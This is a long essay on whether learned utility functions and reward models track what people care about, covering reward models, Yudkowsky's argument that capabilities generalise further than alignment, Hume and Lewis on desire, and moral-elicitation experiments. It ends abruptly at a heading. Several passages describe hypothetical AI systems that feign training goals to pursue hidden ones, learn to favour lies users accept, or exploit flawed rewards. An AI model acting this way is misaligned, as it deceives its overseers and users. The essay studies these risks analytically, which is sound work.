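# Learned Utility Functions and the Facts About What Humans Care About

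## Utility functions, learned valuations and what they could answer to

A learned utility function scores outcomes from worse to better, and a machine-learning system learns it from data about people instead of getting it from a programmer. Engineers rely on such functions because nobody can write down in full what people want. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a learned function can track what people actually care about or only reflects the clicks, ratings and examples that produced it.

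Video and social media sites, for example, use software that scores candidate items for each user and shows the ones with the highest scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that many papers on such systems treat the task as showing people what they are most likely to engage with, and presume that this is also what they find most rewarding. Suppose a user spends an hour on quarrels between strangers and afterwards wishes she had gone to bed. A feed that learns from her clicks will still score quarrels highly. Could any training have produced scores that agree with her later judgment, and is that judgment what the scores should agree with?

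### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

An *outcome* is any way things could turn out, such as a dinner, an answer from a chatbot, or the state of the world in 2100. A person's *preference order* ranks outcomes and must be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she likes b at least as much as a, and c at least as much as b, she also likes c at least as much as a. A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers and equal numbers to outcomes she is indifferent between. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive.

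Numbers of this kind show only the order of a person's preferences, so they are useless for choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If only the order matters, the 5 could equally be a 10, which raises the second average to 5. The second gamble then has the higher average, though nothing about the person has changed.

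In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered an idea of Frank Ramsey's from 1926: we can learn more from someone's preferences by asking about lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances. They added two conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if b lies between a and c in someone's ranking, some gamble between a and c is as good to her as b. Independence means that if she likes b at least as much as a, mixing each of them with the same chance of some third outcome does not reverse her ranking. Their theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u represents her as ranking lotteries by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This u is unique except for its scale and zero point, so every other function that represents her preferences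 this way has the form k·u + m, with k positive.

Suppose Ana's utilities for a night at home, a film and a concert are 0, 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 3.4 and 5, which describe her just as well, so the 0.6 does not measure an amount of anything in Ana. Both sets of numbers represent her indifference between the film for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of the night at home. On the first scale the lottery is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and on the second 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, in each case the utility of the film. Her indifference is a fact about her that someone could discover by offering her gambles, or be wrong about.

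The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that temperature works the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales, but the relative sizes of the gaps between temperatures are the same in both units. Utilities also can't be compared across people. Even if Ben's numbers are also 0, 0.6 and 1, the concert may be wonderful for Ana and only the least bad option for Ben.

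The theorem covers only people whose preferences meet the conditions, and many people's do not. The economist Maurice Allais gave the standard example in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version uses 100 tickets. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people choose a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing over one in which 34 pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing. The two problems differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one picks. The independence condition therefore forbids this combination of choices, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes yields both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a utility function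 would at best summarise the products of valuing. Any utility function for human beings is therefore an approximation, though it could still approximate something real.

### How a network learns scores from comparisons

A *reward model* is a network trained on human comparisons to score outputs. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers train the reward model until its scores fit many thousands of these picks, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

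The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes in this form:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the two scores, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For each pick, the training procedure computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the network to lower the average loss. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen response already scores one point higher and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding a constant to every score has no effect, and scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability as scores of 3 and 2.

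The zero point is thus as arbitrary as it was for Ana, but the unit is not, since doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data. One surprising result is that annotators who make mistakes reveal more than annotators who never do. An infallible annotator always picks the better option, however small the margin, so the choices reveal only the order of the options. If an annotator errs more often when the options are close in value, the error rates also reveal the margins. This inference, however, needs unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form.

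A score difference of 1 therefore measures something different from Ana's 60%. It means that people pick one response over the other 73% of the time, whereas her 60% measures what she would risk. For example, nearly everyone will choose a sentence without a typing error over the same sentence with one, so the formula assigns that pair a large score difference, even though hardly anyone would risk much to get the correct sentence.

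When annotators disagree, the percentage describes the group rather than any one person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat it as the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and show that fitting scores to these shares amounts to holding a vote. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks each response by its average share of support against a randomly drawn rival, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% support against each rival, while B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B therefore gets the top score although most annotators prefer A to it, and no annotator holds the resulting order, B, A, C. The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. If three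 paraphrases of A are added and annotators are indifferent among the four versions, A overtakes B even though every annotator still ranks A, B and C as before.

### Four things that can come apart

The *training signal* is the data, ratings or rewards a system learned from. The *learned valuation* is the ranking of outcomes the system acquired, whether it stores the ranking explicitly, as a reward model does, or shows it only in its choices. The *intended objective* is what the people who trained the system wanted it to pursue. All three differ from *what people care about*, where "people" includes many who were not involved in the training.

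In chess, the utility function hardly differs from what its developers want. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the whole function in one line: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. In other domains, the two quickly diverge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, so the signal favours confidence when the developers wanted accuracy.

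A valuation can also go wrong when the annotators' picks were sensible. Van Roy retells a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared short clips of play from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People naturally favour clips that bring the player nearer to the key, but the fitting procedure treated their choices as judgments only of what happened inside each clip. It therefore assigned value to the top of the ladder itself, and the trained player climbed there and stalled.

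Small errors of this kind can be ruinous, as a model in Van Roy's notes shows. A player waits in a neutral state worth 0, passes through a toll state worth −1, and reaches a prize worth, say, 20, after which it must wait again for 100 steps on average. Repeating this loop earns about 0.2 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the toll state is 1 instead of −1, because that state lies on the way to the prize. Staying in the toll state then scores 1 per step, far more than the loop, so a player that maximises the learned reward stays there for good and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst available.

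The intended objective can itself be the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers typically describe worries about misdirected AI as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one humans intended. If a company wants its feed to maximise time on the site and the feed does so, there is no such mismatch, but a user who stays on the site after meaning to go to bed is still no better off.

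### Standards a valuation might answer to

A learned valuation can only be judged right or wrong against something, and one candidate is the facts about what people care about. If Ana cares more about her sister's health than about her own income, a valuation that ranks her income higher is wrong about Ana. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay in a series on learning values from human behaviour, defines the goal as a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a system pursuing it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Copying people would not be enough, because a copy would repeat their mistakes. Inferring values from behaviour therefore requires some account of which behaviour was mistaken.

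The other candidate is moral facts, which exist if moral realism is right that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Suppose most people in a society care a great deal about keeping a despised minority poor. A valuation that ranks outcomes accordingly accurately represents what those people care about, but it is wrong about morality if there are moral facts and they condemn oppression. Accuracy about what people care about is therefore no evidence of accuracy about moral facts, or the reverse.

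There may also be no standard. On this view, "the true human utility function" refers to nothing, and learned valuations differ without any of them being more correct. In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader thought it obvious that they could have ended up with different values had they encountered two writers' work in the opposite order. Someone replied that one could in principle rank all possible courses of action, take the best, and find a utility function that recommends it; such a function exists as long as the ranking does. The first reader answered that "best" is as obscure as "true" was. That answer seems right, since the reply assumes the standard it needs to derive a utility function. But the objection is strongest against a complete and exact ranking. Someone whose views on charity depend on what they read may still care about their children regardless,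 and a learned valuation could be wrong about that.

### Tracking, and a street map learned from taxi rides

A valuation *tracks* people's values if it follows those values rather than the training signal when the two differ. When they agree, success can't show which one the valuation is following. This limits what the ordinary checks on a reward model can establish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls such a model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device" and recommends, among other checks, testing it on comparisons held out of training. But held-out comparisons usually come from the same kind of annotators, with the same bias toward confident prose, so a reward model that had learned that bias would do well on them.

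The fact that a valuation came from training does not show that it can only reflect the training signal, and so cannot track anything else. The same argument would apply to what networks learn about streets, and would rule out too much. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next turn of taxi rides through Manhattan. The data gave each ride's origin, destination and compass directions, but no map. The networks produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time. But the street plan that the researchers reconstructed from the outputs contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations, and the networks' route-finding broke down when detours forced them off course. The researchers concluded that the networks were far from having recovered the real map. They also pointed out that high scores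 on easy cases prove little. In a variant of Connect-4 with columns 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet contains no information about the board.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network that had learned from random routes and found a faithful map after all. From the network's internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they artificially activated the network's representation of an intersection and fed in a move, the representation of the correct next intersection increased most for 76.6% of the streets they tested. The errors arose because the representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and the network fails to track its position on unfamiliar routes. Everything in the map came from training, but its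 accuracy still depends on whether it matches Manhattan's streets, which is how the researchers checked it.

The parallel with values is limited. Every training ride followed real streets, so the training signal was always accurate about where the streets run. The random routes also wandered, and the network learned that too. Beckmann and colleagues found a single internal direction that controls how much the routes wander, and adjusting it can produce shortest-path behaviour. The same network had learned both the layout of the city and the habits of its data, and a reward model might similarly learn both what annotators care about and how easily a confident tone sways them.

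A test for tracking therefore needs cases in which annotators' picks and what people care about give opposite rankings. Testers could pair a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, on a subject where annotators are known to fall for confidence and people want the truth. A reward model that scores the right answer higher is following something other than the annotators' picks on that subject. Such cases are easy to build in arithmetic, because testers can work out the answer themselves, and for Manhattan there was a street map to check against. There is no comparable reference for what people care about, so testers must first establish that for the case at hand without relying on the training signal.

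## Why wrong beliefs are corrected and wrong values may not be

The networks that learned Manhattan's streets were modeling a real city, so a wrong turn could show up as an error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks values are different. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone, he argues that the world corrects a learner's false beliefs but not its wrong values. If he is right, a system could become extremely good at discovering facts, including facts about people, while its learned values stay where training left them.

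### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument starts with questions of fact, such as what the environment is like and which actions have which results. Each has one right answer or a small cluster of them. Suppose a network that forecasts river levels has learned that rain in the hills takes two days to reach the town, when it really takes one. After every storm it predicts the rise a day late, which increases its loss. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to lower the loss, then moves it toward the right figure. A faulty method of drawing conclusions is corrected in the same way, because it also produces bad forecasts. Nobody has to know the right figure in advance, because the forecasts are compared with measured river levels.

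According to Yudkowsky, utility functions have no single answer of this kind. Endlessly many are possible, and many of them survive reflection. For example, a system that wants above all to compute digits of pi would keep that goal if it considered changing it, because it would see that the change would lead to fewer digits. Such a system need not be mistaken about anything, and it could forecast the river as well as any other.

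Training therefore penalises a wrong value only where it produces behaviour that scores badly. Suppose developers train an assistant on 10,000 comparisons, and in every one the accurate response is also the one that pleases the annotator. An assistant that values accuracy and an assistant that values pleasing people can then have exactly the same loss. They behave differently later, for example when a user would welcome a falsehood and never find out, and by then no error signal pushes either one toward the other's values. Yudkowsky concludes that once a system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training, they will extend further than its alignment, meaning the match between what it pursues and what its makers intended.

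Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection selected for only one thing, success at passing on genes. It produced people with a general ability to reason and a set of wants that had served that end well enough. Their reasoning also worked in places no ancestor had ever seen, including the Moon. But their wants never became a desire to pass on genes, and people invented contraception. Yudkowsky suggests that abilities work so well in new situations because a fairly simple core explains why complicated thinking machinery works, much as a few rules underlie all of arithmetic. He thinks nothing similar underlies caring about the right things.

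One species is weak evidence for a general law. Natural selection could not favour people who would refuse contraception before contraception existed, whereas developers can invent situations and train on them in advance. Yudkowsky expects critics to point out differences between evolution and gradient descent, and he answers that they are discounting the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a fair reason to worry, but it hardly settles how a different process will turn out when the people running it are watching for the problem.

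### Hume on reason and the passions

The idea that facts cannot correct desires is much older than machine learning. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. If he wanted nothing, knowing the total would not move him to act. We learn what causes what by reasoning, but if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning how they are connected gives us no motive to act.

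Hume goes further and denies that a passion can be false. He thinks a belief is a kind of copy, which is false if it doesn't match what it copies. Anger, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, isn't a copy of anything. This is why he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Hume allows two exceptions: a passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, or a person may choose means that will not achieve what she wants. In his example, if I long for a fruit because I think it delicious and you convince me that it isn't, my longing stops. Facts correct this sort of want because I wanted the fruit for its taste. They would also correct a game-playing program that headed for the top of a ladder only because it expected to find a key there. The asymmetry argument instead concerns what a system values for its own sake,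 as with the player of *Montezuma's Revenge* that stalled on its ladder because its learned reward made the top valuable in itself.

Hume held that a basic desire cannot be wrong, but Yudkowsky's asymmetry argument requires only that nothing corrects the desire, even if it is wrong by some standard. Someone who thinks a learned valuation can be mistaken about what Ana cares about, and so rejects Hume's view for such valuations, may still accept every premise about training in *AGI Ruin*.

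### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers now usually express Hume's contrast as a difference in *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and should change to fit the world, while desires are like the list and prompt people to change the world to fit them.

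Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a definition in 1994. Roughly, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear when one has a perception that it is not dry, whereas a desire that it be dry tends to persist and to dispose one to make it dry. Sobel and Copp argue that this definition fails for both beliefs and desires. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but stops wanting it when they start losing. Smith could reply that the driver doesn't accept what she seems to see, but accepting it would be believing it, so his definition of belief would be circular.

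Sobel and Copp's objection is serious for anyone trying to define belief from scratch. But the asymmetry argument depends only on the observation that some of what a network learns keeps changing in response to evidence and some does not.

A reward model's scores change roles during development. While developers train the model on annotators' comparisons, its scores are like the detective's record, because training changes them when they disagree with an annotator's picks. The developers then freeze the scores and use them to train a chatbot. The scores now work like the shopping list, because training changes the chatbot when its responses fall short of them. Once frozen, the scores no longer have to fit the annotators' picks or anything else.

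### Could believing something good amount to wanting it?

If beliefs about what is good could motivate us as desires do, the asymmetry would shrink, because evidence that corrected the beliefs would change the desires too. In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis considers a case in which a belief seems to move you against your desires. Your hiring committee has to choose between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Lewis, defending Hume, answers that some desires are cold, and that you wanted to hire the best candidate even though the prospect gave you no pleasure.

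Lewis then asked whether a rational person's desires could simply match her beliefs about the good. Write A for "Meane gets the job", C for a person's degree of belief and V for how strongly she desires something, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposal, which he called Desire-as-Belief, is that for every A:

V(A) = C(A is good)

Lewis showed that this clashes with the standard rule for learning from evidence. His 1988 proof is algebraic, and *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) describes the simpler one he gave in 1996. In a version with numbers, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Meane gets the job and a 50% chance that his getting it would be good, and you regard the two questions as unconnected. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of the two statements is true. Later you learn that Meane did get the job.

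| Possibility | At first | After the colleague's news | After learning that Meane got the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gets it, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| He gets it, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| He doesn't get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| He doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total belief that his getting it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

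The colleague's news rules out only the fourth possibility, so the probability of each of the other three rises to 1/3, and your belief that the appointment would be good rises to 2/3. But the good and bad possibilities in which Meane gets the job are still equally likely, so your belief drops back to 1/2 when you hear that he got it.

If desire equals belief in goodness, your desire that Meane get the job must also go up to 2/3 and down again. Lewis held that it cannot change at the last step, because learning that something is true should not change how desirable you think it is. Later writers call this assumption Invariance. Given Invariance, you can keep your desires equal to your beliefs about the good only by refusing to revise those beliefs in the ordinary way, and Lewis thought the equality clearly had to be rejected. Hájek and Pettit point out that the gap between the two numbers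 can be large, so the weaker claims of near-equality and proportionality fail as well.

Huw Price replied in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). On his version, you should desire A to the degree that you believe A good *on the supposition that A is true*:

V(A) = C(A is good, given A)

In the example this is 1/2 at every stage, and the problem disappears. Lewis answered that Price's rule is stronger than it seems. As Campbell (2017) reconstructs the answer in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, the rule measures every outcome by its chance of bringing about one objective good, the same for everyone. Rational people who started with the same opinions and saw the same evidence would then have to want the same things. Campbell objects that each person could have her own standard, so equally informed people could still want different things. He also denies that "A" and "A is good" can be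 unconnected in the way the table assumes. If Desire-as-Belief is true, he argues, belief in "A is good" is already a belief about what would happen given A, so learning A cannot change it. As he admits, other work by Lewis purports to prove that no proposition can behave like that, but philosophers dispute that proof too.

Hájek and Pettit found another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. Lewis's proof holds the meaning of "A is good" fixed while the person's beliefs change. But if "good" works more like "here", and calling the appointment good means that you approve of it, then a change in your state of mind may also change what the sentence means, and the proof doesn't apply. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it avoided his conclusion too easily to be worthwhile. It also implies that if you call the appointment good and I call it bad, we may both be correctly reporting our attitudes,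 and we no longer disagree about any fact. Hájek and Pettit answer that people usually assume that their minds work alike, so a difference in approval is a sign that somebody has gone wrong and is worth arguing about.

The assumption of Invariance is also disputed. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson show that it contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, the desirability of A measures how welcome the news of A would be, and news you already have is neither welcome nor unwelcome. The desirability of Meane getting the job must therefore move toward neutral as you become certain of it. Lewis's proof fails as a result, but so does the view he was attacking, at least in every version on which things are simply good or not good, because Bradley and Stefánsson give a separate counterexample to those versions. They instead defend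 a proposal from Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. If an appointment has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, that person should desire it to degree 3. They find this consistent with decision theory so long as the content of claims about value can change as beliefs do.

Lewis's theorem rules out the simplest link between believing and wanting, but it does not rule out more complex ones. An engineer could build a machine that values things according to its estimate of their expected goodness, and designers of agents that are uncertain about human preferences attempt something similar. But none of these links would make a machine care about people merely because it understood them. They connect wanting a thing with believing that the thing is good, and a rational agent could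 be certain, and correct, that people care about a thing without concluding anything about what is good.

### Does training hit back?

The obvious objection to Yudkowsky is that developers deliberately train values too, since they choose what the loss function penalizes. If half of the training examples reward an assistant for treating people well, a wrong valuation raises its loss on those examples just as a false belief does on the others. On this view, reality has no special role in correcting beliefs, because training adjusts a network only in response to the loss.

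Defenders of the asymmetry reply that the loss applies only to cases in the training data, and that values lack the features that let knowledge generalize beyond those cases. One of them gives the example of trying to build a machine that plays Atari games well and wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Suppose the machine actually wants digits of pi, and has worked out that making diamond for now will get it more of them. It behaves just as the developers hoped, so training has nothing to correct. Whatever makes the machine better at one game also usually helps with the next, but getting better at games doesn't make it care more about diamond. And if training gets halfway, so that the machine values carbon atoms in general, having half of the right goal doesn't lead it to acquire the rest.

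Critics dispute the last claim. They argue that an assistant that has learned never to lie will lose reward when the right response was to mislead a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, and so it will learn the exception. On their view, feedback corrects large mistakes first and then smaller ones, much as a simulated robot stumbles before it walks cleanly. This seems right, but the correction in this example comes from a person who thought to include the murderer in the training data and graded the answer correctly.

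Knowledge also fails outside its training, as when detours forced the taxi networks off familiar routes and they got lost. But a taxi network that kept learning in the real city would be corrected when it tried to drive over a flyover that didn't exist, even if no person had noticed the error. If an assistant wrongly values approval above accuracy, mistakes that please users count as successes by its own standard, so only a person who notices the problem and objects can correct it.

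The correction may even push values the wrong way. *AGI Ruin* points out that human raters make regular and predictable errors, so the best available prediction of their ratings includes those errors. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay on AI alignment, gives the example of a chatbot that proposes replies and a component called the critic that learns to predict how much reward the user will give each one. The chatbot already represents both what is true and what the user believes, because it needs both to predict the user's response. The critic could learn to mark down replies that conflict with the facts or, with about the same amount of machinery, replies that conflict with the user's beliefs. When the chatbot tells a lie that the user accepts, or a truth that the user wrongly rejects, a critic that relies on the user's beliefs predicts the reward more accurately, so training favours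 it.

This is a thought experiment, and researchers have since run real experiments on what training instils. *What Values May an AI Learn?* also notes that its critic starts from nothing, whereas today's language models start from human writing, which probably helps to explain why they are mostly nice. It suggests stopping the critic's training before the critic gets good enough to exploit the user's errors, or giving raters AI assistance so that they make fewer errors. But Yudkowsky's central premise is that nothing corrects wrong values away from the training data. In this case, training works against the right value even on the training data, and more training of the same kind would make matters worse.

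### What people value is also something to predict

Another objection uses the argument's first premise against its conclusion. What people value is a fact about the world, and a network that has to predict what people write, buy, forgive and complain about will predict badly if it is wrong about what matters to them. Prediction errors should therefore correct its beliefs about human values as well as its beliefs about rivers, and it should learn an accurate account of those values as part of becoming generally competent.

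People disputed how much this would help long before language models existed. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then using that recogniser as the utility function of a more intelligent machine. Yudkowsky objected that the result would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. People still disagree about what he meant. On one reading, he doubted that the recogniser would learn to identify happiness rather than smiles. On the other, he thought that a powerful machine would understand what its makers had meant but pursue smiles anyway, because its training had taught it to.

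Yudkowsky's 2008 writing supports the first reading. He said the real problem was "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good" that no set of training examples can fully mark out. He also called it wishful thinking to think one could get a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games. That example looks weaker now that the network behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, choosing its moves without search, has won 85% of its games against a strong conventional program. Networks turned out to be much better at learning intricate categories from examples than most people expected.

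By 2023, language models such as GPT-4 could judge ordinary situations about as sensibly as a typical person. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that year that this should change people's minds about values. He said earlier writing had treated it as very hard to obtain a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would, in a form developers could run, and that such a function now more or less existed. He did not infer that the models cared about the outcomes.

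Some of his critics answered that they had been saying for a decade that an advanced AI would know what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Others questioned whether the models have learned even that. People's values change when they reflect, and even a very intelligent person cannot say where that reflection would end. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that an unfriendly AI would have no reason to find out. It would need to predict which of its actions people will approve of, and for that purpose it would group bribes and convincing lies with good deeds. It could ignore what people would approve of after long thought and with all the facts, because that does not affect what they do now. But he conceded that it might be a short step from an accurate model of how people reason about morals to an idealised version of that reasoning.

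Critics also argued that timing matters. A system's understanding of what people value helps much more if it comes while developers can still change the system's goals than if it comes only after the system has become too capable to correct. Judging by the written record, Barnett has a point, at least about 2008. If developers can get a fairly good ranking early, one part of the problem is smaller than it once seemed, whatever anyone predicted.

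### Moral judgements without moral labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests how much networks learn about human values just from predicting text. It uses four *base models*, networks that have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. The models had to mark as true or false 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. One claim in the collection is that it's polite to quit a job with no notice.

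The researchers gave the models no correct answers to learn from. They used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which starts by labelling a few claims at random and then keeps proposing labels for others. It looks for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the rest and no two contradict each other. Usually it keeps a change only if the set improves, but to avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the set worse. The researchers used human judgements only at the end, to check the result.

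All four models' labels matched the human labels at least 81% of the time. Without the algorithm, the smaller Llama base model had done barely better than guessing, and the larger one had reached about 75%. Alizadeh and colleagues then trained each model further on the labels it had produced, and three of the four slightly outperformed versions trained on human labels.

Results on a second collection, ETHICS, varied with the kind of question. In everyday cases of right and wrong, Mistral rose from 67% to 96% and the smaller Llama from 65% to 86%. The hardest items required judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, such as an afternoon of hide-and-seek that delights a little brother or one that tires him out for a nap. On these, the smaller Llama rose only from 52% to 60% and Mistral from 49% to 60%, though the larger Llama reached 82%. The low scores are a problem for reading a utility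 function off a small base model, because a utility function compares outcomes as better or worse.

The algorithm also made the models more even-handed. Alizadeh and colleagues tested 8,094 statements that assign a human right to one of 213 groups of people. The share wrongly denied was 12% for the base models, about 10% for the chat versions and 4% for the coherent labels. All the models did better on statements that a group *should* have a right than on statements that it *has* the right, so some of the errors may be accurate reports of how the world treats the group.

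These results support the claim that a network learns a good deal about people's moral opinions by learning to predict people. They do not quite show that it learned morality unaided, because both collections were public before the models' training and the models may have seen some of the answers. The measure of success is also agreement with crowdworkers, many of them English speakers in a few rich countries, and a prejudice they shared would be just as coherent as a sound judgement. The algorithm finds the most prominent pattern in what the model has learned, which here was close to the crowdworkers' opinions.

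### Knowing and being moved

A network's ranking of what people value can be accurate on nearly everything and still be a bad thing to maximise. Hibbard's proposal would have this problem even with a better recogniser, because it would amount to making the network's knowledge of human values the goal. Suppose the true worth of 1,000 plans runs from 0 to 10, and a model scores 990 of them exactly right but gives 12 to each of ten terrible ones. The model is 99% accurate, but a machine that picks the plan with the highest score will pick a terrible one every time. A capable planner makes this worse because it considers unusual plans, where a model that learned from ordinary human writing is most likely to be wrong.

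A system could have a ranking with no errors and still not act on it. Some people understand others' values very well and are unmoved by them. A swindler who phones pensioners pretending to be their grandchild has to know whom they love and what they fear, and the better he knows this, the more money he gets. He would do well on a questionnaire about what matters to old people. The base models' scores of 81% and 96% are the same kind of result, since the models only marked claims as true or false. To find out whether the swindler cares, we would have to see what he does with a pensioner's savings when he is sure that nobody will check.

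## What could make it a fact that a person cares about something

A swindler can be right about what a pensioner cares about only if some fact makes him right. Usually nobody needs to ask what that fact consists of, because the signs agree. The pensioner says she loves her grandson, spends her savings on him, and would be ashamed not to. The signs conflict for Joan, who smokes a pack a day but has told her doctor for six years that she wants to quit. Some nights she throws a full pack in the bin, and the next morning she buys another. Whether she cares more about smoking or about stopping depends on what caring is, and philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed accounts that imply different answers.

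### What Joan does and what she says

Many economists infer preferences from choices. According to the theory of *revealed preference*, Joan prefers one thing to another if she picks it when she could have had the other. The theory has some appeal because she has to give something up when she chooses, but not when she talks. A man who has talked for twenty years about writing a novel but has never written a page may care about it less than he believes. According to the theory, Joan prefers to smoke in the mornings and not to smoke at midnight. An economist could answer that her preferences change twice a day, but then she could never act against her own preferences, which is exactly what she complains of doing.

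Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that "what she most wants" can mean either the desire that moves her or the thing she judges best. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. According to Watson, the player sees no good at all in the injury, not even a small good that is outweighed, but wants to cause it anyway. Watson also allows for conflicts like Joan's. She sees some good in cigarettes, but wants them more strongly than she values them.

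*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, point at one, and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. If their choices settled what they preferred, these children would prefer two treats to five. Sotala also cites evidence that the brain handles wanting and liking separately, and guesses that the values worth learning are those that involve liking. Suppose Joan wants to quit smoking, but she enjoys her first cigarette of the day and hardly notices the fifteenth. If caring requires liking, she cares about the morning cigarette and smokes the rest out of compulsion. That sounds plausible, but it doesn't account for her wish to quit.

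Joan's own statements don't settle what she cares about, because they change with the setting. At a party she tells a friend that smoking is the one thing she does purely for herself, and she is as sincere there as at the doctor's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's finding that people's stated preferences about an experience vary with when they are asked. People can also be sincere and mistaken. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A gives him what he asked for but doesn't help him. Fred asked for the box because he already wanted the diamond, so his request can't be what made it true that he wanted the diamond.

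### Wanting to want

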